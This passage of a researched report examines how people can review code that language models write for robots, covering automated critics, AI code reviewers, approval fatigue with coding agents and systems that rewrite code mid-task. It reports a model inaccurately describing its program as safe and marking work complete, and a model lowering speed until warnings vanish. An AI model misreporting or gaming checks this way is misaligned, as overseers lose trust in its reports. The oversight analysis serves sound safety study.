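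Each warning comes with a suggestion, such as slowing the robot during `move_to` actions. If the user presses a "Fix" button, the system sends the message to the language model, which revises the program. The user can then read the new version and run it again.

### Why not put the rules in the prompt?

A simpler method would be to give the language model the rules and ask it to check its own program. Kim and colleagues tried this on three tasks and compared the results with those from the external critics. Each critic gave a program 2 points for OK, 1 for a warning and 0 for an error, for a maximum total of 10.

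| Task | Rules in the prompt | External critics |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 5 | 8 |
| Sorting | 8 | 8 |
| Preparing breakfast | 6 | 7 |
| Average | 6.3 | 7.7 |

With the rules in the prompt, the model often described its program as safe when the robot's motion was unsafe. In one case it wrote that it had reduced the speed "to enhance safety", but the robot still moved unsafely. The model had no trace, so it could report only that it had added the right kind of command.

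The comparison favours the external critics because they also did the scoring, and it covers only three tasks. The model with the rules in its prompt also made fewer attempts, 2.3 on average compared with five every time with the external critics, because it stopped once it had marked its work complete. But that early stopping is part of the problem, since a model that wrongly marks its work complete won't correct the remaining faults.

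A program that causes a collision can still score 8 if four critics give it full marks, so a score of 8 does not show that a program is safe. Neither method removed the pinch points.

### What 18 users did with the critics

In Kim and colleagues' user study, 18 people aged 19 to 68 programmed a robot arm for the same three tasks. One group had the critics and the "Fix" buttons, and the other had the same system without them.

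| Task | With critics | Without critics | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.78 | 5.56 | Yes |
| Sorting | 6.67 | 5.44 | Yes |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.56 | 3.89 | No |

The critics also produced these scores, so only one group could see in advance what would lose it points. The result shows that people can use the warnings to remove the problems behind them, but not that an independent expert would find the programs safer. Kim and colleagues did not have robotics experts validate the critics. The programs made with critics still lost more than three points on average, so many problems remained.

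The participants used the critics in very different ways. One admitted to being "kind of lazy" and pressing the buttons without studying the warnings. Another wanted to get the task working first and used the critics for fine-tuning. A third found a fix too cautious, because the robot got stuck avoiding an object it could have passed over.

The model also had few ways to solve a problem. When there was a speed warning, instead of looking for a better path, it kept lowering the robot's speed until the warning disappeared. A user who presses "Fix" until every warning is gone may end up with a slow robot that still takes a poor route.

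### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review a program without a fixed list of rules, so it might find faults that nobody anticipated. The best recent measurements come from ordinary software. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude models review 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 changes had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong.

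At its high effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 30 of the 55 wrong changes (55%) and 2 of the 35 correct ones (6%). Kaufman and Murali's programmers, who had a different task, flagged 49% of wrong assertions and 26% of correct ones. If these rates applied to robot programs of which 5% were dangerous, 2.5% of the programs Claude approved would be dangerous, compared with 3.5% for the programmers. The larger gain would be in false alarms, since about a third of the programs Claude rejected would be dangerous, compared with 9% of those the programmers flagged.

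AI reviewers can be superficial too. At the low effort setting, Opus approved 18 changes without any reasoning, and six of them were wrong. The verdict doesn't show the effort setting, so a company that relies on such a reviewer should find out which setting is in use.

A newer model can find many more bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 code changes with known bugs. Counting only each reviewer's five most important comments, Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs, while Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, identified 47.7%. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports that the best systems it tested found only about a third of known defects, but most of those systems couldn't run code or use other tools.

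The AI reviewers in Yang and colleagues' study did worse when a bug wasn't visible in the changed code, and they sometimes trusted misleading comments. Both weaknesses matter for robots. A model could notice that the basketball program mixes pixels with positions on the court if it has the library's documentation, but if it has only the code, it lacks the same facts that a human reader lacks.

### What people still have to decide

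Software can compare a program with a request, but only the user can say whether the request expresses what they want. Shen and colleagues ran into this problem with their own test. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failing test checked behaviour that the request may not have required. Some of Claude's apparent mistakes may therefore have been reasonable readings of an incomplete request. A robot user who asks for "the samples" to go in the bin may mean only the failed ones, which checking the program would not reveal.

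People also have to supply facts about the scene. Kim and colleagues' collision critic can't detect a collision with a cup that is missing from its scene file. VeBot reduces this problem by updating its map, but Nie and colleagues leave unexpected changes in the surroundings to future work. Someone in the room can see that a colleague is about to walk past.

Somebody then has to decide how much risk is acceptable. One of Kim and colleagues' participants ignored the joint-speed warnings because they assumed the robot would work behind a barrier. That is sensible if there is a barrier but otherwise dangerous. The critic can calculate a speed of 1.2 metres a second, but whether that speed is acceptable depends on who can get near the arm and what the gripper is holding.

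Different people should make these decisions. An end user is well placed to decide which samples belong in the bin. Someone who understands the robot and has assessed the workplace should set the speed limit, and the end user shouldn't be able to raise it to make a program run.

### Do automatic checks make reviewers careless?

A reviewer who expects software to find the faults may stop looking for them. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study at a single company, one respondent worried that reviewers would assume the bot had already flagged any problem. The participant who pressed "Fix" without reading the warnings behaved similarly.

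In the best experiment on the subject, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed code either from scratch or starting from a review by ChatGPT. With the automatic review, they reported more minor issues but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. Yang and colleagues say the automatic review redirected the developers' attention. The developers didn't clearly miss more serious issues, so the experiment doesn't show that they became careless, but a list of small problems can keep a reviewer busy without making the program safer.

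The best combined figures for people and AI do not account for this possible loss. Yang and colleagues estimate that human reviewers and Claude Opus 5 would together find 82.1% of the bugs. They add the bugs that people found on their own to those that only the AI found, which assumes that people would still find all the same bugs after seeing the AI's comments.

The harm from a reviewer's carelessness depends on how many faults the software covers. Suppose that a careful reviewer working alone catches 50 of 100 dangerous programs. Suppose also that 60 of the programs have a fault the software is designed to detect, and that it catches 90% of those, or 54. If the reviewer stays careful and catches half of the remaining 46, the total is 77. If the reviewer approves everything the software passes, the total is 54, still slightly more than the careful reviewer's 50.

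But if only 40 of the 100 programs have a fault the software can detect, it catches 36 of them, and the careless reviewer catches no others. The company would then be safer with a careful reviewer and no software. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for robot programs. Even for ordinary software, reviewers' tendency to over-trust automation still needs controlled studies, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

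The objection is weakest against limits in the function library, because a time-out works however little attention the reviewer pays. A row of green ticks on a screen is most open to it, since a tired reviewer could easily take the ticks as approval of the whole program. A better screen would also list what the software had not checked. For RoboCritics, it could read: "No collision found between the gripper and the six listed objects. Elbow not checked. People not checked."

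## Is there time to review when operators are busy and agents keep rewriting the code?

In the experiments on reading code, people judged a few items and had no other work to do. An operator would have to check one program after another between other jobs, and most of the programs might be sound. Users of coding agents are in a similar position, because an agent can ask for permission many times an hour. Anthropic, an AI company, has published figures on how users respond to these requests.

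### What happens after fifty prompts

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people clicked "approve" so often that they stopped looking closely, and calls this "approval fatigue". Users approved 93% of the prompts, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, which cites Anthropic's data. By August 2026 the figure had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

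If one command in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic also ran a better test, in which it showed testers commands known to be dangerous. According to Hyrax, a software vendor, the testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, software that judges each command automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate didn't fall as sessions went on.

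If people also reject 3% of safe commands, roughly what the 97% approval rate implies, review removes about 11% of the danger at a hit rate of 13.6% and only about 2% at a hit rate of 5%. At the rates Kaufman and Murali measured for assertions, it removes about 30%.

These figures may not carry over to robots. A virtual arm heading for a shelf is much easier to understand than a computer command, and an operator who is about to stand next to the real arm has a strong reason to look. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it used the comparison to justify letting the classifier replace most of the prompts. Even so, if an operator had to approve a robot's programs every few minutes and they were nearly always right, the operator would have the same reason to stop reading them.

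People were much more willing to reject plans, the outlines of a whole task that Claude Code can present before it starts, and turned down 39% of them. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve single prompts by reflex. Some users may have rejected a plan because they had changed their minds, not because they had found a fault. Still, the contrast is large enough to suggest that people think harder about one decision on a whole task than about each of many decisions on single steps.

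Experienced users often let an agent run without approving its steps. In an Anthropic study covered by The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki, an online summary of the study, the share was over 40% among users with at least 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that these experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. That can work well for software, where a user can often undo a mistake, but a robot may hit something before anyone interrupts it.

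Some users save their attention for the work that matters most. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed, but goes back to individual approvals for work that affects other teams. A robot operator could likewise individually approve programs that bring the arm near people, if there were a reliable way to identify those programs first.

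### Thirty seconds per program

The figures from Claude Code measure the effect of repetition. Time pressure is a separate problem, and a simple calculation shows how quickly it builds.

Suppose that a robot receives 24 new requests in an eight-hour shift and that reviewing a program takes five minutes. The total is

24 × 5 = 120 minutes,

a quarter of the shift. The numbers are invented, but five minutes isn't generous. Ore and colleagues' programmers took more than two minutes to identify the unit of a single variable correctly.

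Each rejected program adds to the total because the model writes a replacement, which also needs a review. If a reviewer rejects a share r of all programs, each request needs 1/(1 − r) reviews on average. At a rejection rate of 22%, the 24 requests need about 31 reviews, which take 154 minutes.

Now suppose a coding agent runs the robot and revises its program four times per request in response to what happens. The operator then has 120 versions to read instead of 24, which takes ten hours, two hours longer than the shift. An operator who can spare only one hour has 30 seconds per version. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study spent more than three times as long on a one-line assertion and still missed half of the wrong ones.

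### Tools that stay fixed

In 2022, a model typically wrote one short program per request, although Liang and colleagues' system could already generate more code during a run. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) surveys the newer practice, in which agents run code, observe the result, revise the code and keep parts of it for later. It lists human oversight of safety-critical actions as an open problem.

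URAI, the two-agent system that Ge and colleagues described in September 2026, keeps some of the code fixed while the robot works. A programming agent writes the tools, and a person can guide it in ordinary language. Each tool must pass validation, and Ge and colleagues freeze the passing version before they evaluate the system. An execution agent then chooses a tool after every motion and sets its parameters, such as the point where the gripper should close. The tool plans the whole motion before the arm moves, and software rejects the call if the plan fails a check.

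With Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as execution agents, this method succeeded in 56% of simulated attempts, against 24% for whole programs written in advance. The models writing whole programs could first inspect the scene and make dry runs, and their programs could branch on each tool's result. Yet when Ge and colleagues paired the attempts by model, task and starting layout, only the step-by-step method succeeded in 17 pairs, and only the advance program succeeded in one.

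URAI's procedure doesn't require a person to read the tools, but a good time to read them is before they are frozen. The simulated trials used 13 reusable tools, plus a special one for pouring balls. Reading the 13 at 30 minutes each would take six and a half hours. This would only need to be done once, and a robotics expert could do it instead of the operator.

But even a well-reviewed tool can fail with the wrong parameters. In a clothes-folding test, a person who chose the grasping points succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts, while four agents using the same frozen tool succeeded in 3 of 20. In most of the failed attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the gripper first closed at the tip of a sleeve, where there was nothing to hold, a mistake that nobody could have found by reviewing the tool's code.

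An operator could instead approve each call after looking at the tool, its parameters and the planned motion. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 3.5 motion calls per attempt, compared with about 22 when it controlled the gripper directly. At that rate, an operator would still have to make 84 approvals for 24 requests, and would reach the fiftieth approval during the fifteenth request.

URAI also limits how long an approval can take. Each call relies on a camera observation that expires after 120 seconds or as soon as the robot moves, and the software refuses calls based on expired observations. The rule makes sense because somebody may have moved an object in the meantime. But the agent's reasoning takes up part of the 120 seconds, so the operator would have less than that to decide.

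### Code that changes while the robot is in use

*Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026) lets untrained people control a group of robots with hand gestures. The user demonstrates a gesture and describes what the robots should do, and a language model writes the code that connects the two. The model does not intervene while the user controls the robots, but the user can ask for a change at any time, even mid-task.

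The instructions to the model forbid it to ask the user for feedback on the code. This is reasonable when the user can't read code, and software does part of the checking instead. It tests whether each piece of code is valid and compiles, and sends faulty code back to the model without involving the user. If the code causes an error on a robot, the software automatically requests a repair. These checks wouldn't catch a program that moves 50 robots backwards when the user meant forwards, because it would still compile, so the user would have to notice the mistake by watching.

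CaP-X gives people more chances to read the code. The agent writes a program, the robot runs it to the end, and the agent uses the result to write the next one. A person can comment between rounds, but Fu and colleagues make this optional. In their strongest version, models write nine candidate programs per round, and another agent merges them into the one that runs. A reviewer needs to read only the merged program, but it may not match any of the nine.

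That version also reuses nine functions that a model selected from earlier programs, few enough for an expert to read carefully. Those programs had succeeded in simulation, which is good evidence that the functions work but weaker evidence that they are safe, since a program can pass very close to an obstacle and still succeed.

In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes and revises programs throughout the task. A separate controller keeps the arm within workspace and motion limits. People judge whether the task succeeded, but the process has no step for them to approve the code.

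Some of that code would be hard for an operator to judge. In one run, the agent wrote a program to work out how a pin was sitting in the gripper. The program fitted a flat surface to points in a depth image using singular value decomposition, a technique from linear algebra. The agent then extended it to calculate where the gripper should go, and used the answer in its next command. A reviewer would need to understand the geometry to know whether that command was right.

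Approvals would also slow the robot down. A faster version of the system groups several actions together and stops if a measurement fails or the arm misses its target. It built two towers of blocks in 6.6 minutes on average. If an operator had to spend a minute approving each of ten pieces of code, the same job would take 16.6 minutes.

Freezing the code would make review easier, but it did badly in the paper's comparison. Jia and colleagues also tested ASPIRE, which refines a program in simulation and on the real robot and then leaves it unchanged. When the task was to build a pyramid, ASPIRE's program succeeded in all 25 simulated runs but in only 1 of 10 real attempts, while the agent that kept revising its code succeeded in all 10. They had adapted ASPIRE to their own robot, so its developers might have got better results. Still, a reviewer who relied on the simulated runs would have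 approved a program that usually failed on the real robot.

### Approving the surroundings once

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in removing people from the process. Its agents run experiments on real robots to improve a robot's policy, the software that chooses its movements.

People do most of their work at the beginning. For each task, agents write code that keeps the robot within safe limits, puts the objects back after each attempt and detects whether the attempt succeeded. People provide a few minutes of example successes and failures and check how well this code works. After that, the agents cannot change it.

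After that, the agents can rewrite the training code and run commands without asking anyone. If the robot breaks a safety limit, the attempt ends and the robot resets. The gripper also has a force limit, so it stalls on a bad contact instead of pushing harder. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes the same division, in which the task, the safety interface and the reset conditions constrain the experiment while the program changes.

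Reviewing every change could take much longer than the robots need to learn the task. When a team of agents learned to insert pins into holes, the ideas in one run were numbered up to at least 76. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take more than six hours. In the experiments on fleet size, eight robots learned the task almost perfectly in about 40 minutes. A reviewer would also learn little about safety from many of the ideas, such as one that changed the batch size, the number of examples the policy learns from at a time.

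The agents' work can produce a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a huge number of learned values that nobody can check line by line. Sometimes the agents produce no finished program. In *Embodied First Exam*, agents could choose how to control simulated robots, and under the conditions closest to a real robot, they mostly sent movements directly. In a soccer task, only agents that had trained a policy won.

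| System | Does a person read the code? | When could someone read it? | What replaces reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| URAI | Not required | Before the tools are frozen | Validation of each tool; checks on each planned motion |
| Auto-HSI | No; the model may not ask for feedback on it | Before an update reaches the robots | Compilation, automatic repair and watching the robots |
| CaP-X | Optional | Between rounds | The results of each program |
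| Agent as Policy | Not required | Between runs, if the agent saves programs for reuse | Limits in the controller; people judge the outcome |
| ENPIRE | Not required; people assess how the limits, reset and success test work | During the initial setup | Fixed limits, bounded grip force and automatic tests of success |

All five are research systems, and a factory could add a review step to any of them.

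### What should a person review instead?

Reading every program is still the best choice for a robot that gets a few new programs a week. The reviewer sees the exact code next to the request that produced it, and can notice if, for example, the code names the wrong box. But with 24 requests a shift and an agent that revises its work, reading everything takes ten hours, and nobody has that much time. A reviewer who hurries may also miss errors in the afternoon that they would have caught in the morning.

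Reviewing reusable tools once moves the work to a quieter time and a better-qualified reviewer. But tools that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. With 13 tools, there are 13³ = 2,197 possible sequences of three, even before the agent chooses parameters. Suppose one tool places a full cup beside a button and another presses the button. Each works in its own test, but when they run in sequence, the arm knocks over the cup on its way to the button. The motion checks on Ge and colleagues' real robot might not prevent this, because they cover only the robot and the table.

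A frozen tool can also be revised later. The programming agent revised the tool used for folding clothes seven times, because the original had rejected the shirt as a large rigid object. One revision changed how the tool estimated the height of the cloth, so that the fingers would let go above an already folded layer. If a person had approved the original, that would have been little reason to trust the eighth version.

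Reviewing only the changes is a practical answer. In the example with 24 requests, suppose that the operator spends five minutes on each first version and one minute on each of the four revisions. The reviews then take 3.6 hours in total instead of ten. However, small changes can add up. If each of seven revisions raises a speed by 10%, the final speed is 1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95 times the original, although no single change looks alarming. A reviewer should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the last one that somebody read in full. Even then, a change can cause trouble in unchanged parts of the program, which the comparison doesn't show.

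A person can approve limits instead of code, deciding where the arm may go, how fast it may move and how hard it may push. Software then enforces those limits on every command. This is the only one of these options that works for programs nobody has written yet, and it also covers trained policies and direct control. But the robot can still do the wrong thing within its limits, such as throwing away good samples.

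Limits are also specific to the job. Xiao and colleagues say they limit grip force to protect the gripper, the parts and the fixtures. In one of their tasks, the robot closes a pair of scissors to cut a plastic tie. A force that would be harmless between two rubber fingers might injure someone when it closes a blade. Whoever approves the limits has to review them again when the robot gets a new tool or people start working closer to it.

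A factory can combine these options. An expert could review the tools and the limits, and the operator could approve one plan for the whole task. Claude Code users reject a high share of plans, which suggests that operators would read the plan. With a system like URAI, though, the plan would only be a forecast, because the agent decides what to do next after every motion.

### Can agents write code that is easier to review?

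*Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models* (Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf, 2026) tests whether instructions can make an agent put more of a robot's behaviour where a reader can see it. The test used Playful, a language in which a short script lists what the robot should do under which conditions, and Python code handles details such as how to detect a person or move an arm.

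The agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, wrote two behaviours for Pepper, a humanoid robot. One greeted visitors, and the other patrolled an area and kept people away. The agent got both working without special instructions, but it hid much of the decision-making in the Python code. An expert then wrote guidelines requiring the script to show every safety constraint and to describe the behaviour fully, so that nobody would need to read the Python.

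| Across both behaviours | Without guidelines | With guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of logic in the script | 40 | 76 |
| Pieces of logic in the Python code | 41 | 19 |
| Ratio of script to Python | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The guidelines also made it easier to review only the new code. With them, 61% of the patrolling robot's Python code came from the greeting robot, compared with 15% without them. Someone who had already reviewed the greeting robot would have had 144 new lines of the agent's Python to read instead of 263.

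These are good signs, but Berenz and colleagues counted where the logic was and didn't test whether anyone understood it. They call the scripts easy to understand and suggest that an expert could check them. The Python code still contains 19 pieces of logic, including 11 conditions that affect what the robot does, so a careful reviewer would have to read that code too. The study also covers only one robot and two simple behaviours.

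A readable script can still leave out important numbers. In Playful, a rule can make the robot grasp a ball when it is "close", but the Python code defines how close that is. A reader would need to look up that distance, just as they would need to check whether `move_to` avoids obstacles.

The order of the rules doesn't matter in Playful, because the robot evaluates all of them continuously, and this makes later changes easier. Berenz and colleagues built the greeting robot through six successive requests, and the agent could add each new requirement without substantially reorganising the script. Reading only the added rules would save a reviewer time but could miss conflicts, because when two rules need the same part of the robot, the one with the higher priority wins. A new rule that turns the robot towards a visitor could override an old one that keeps it away from a staircase, and the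 old rule wouldn't appear among the changes.
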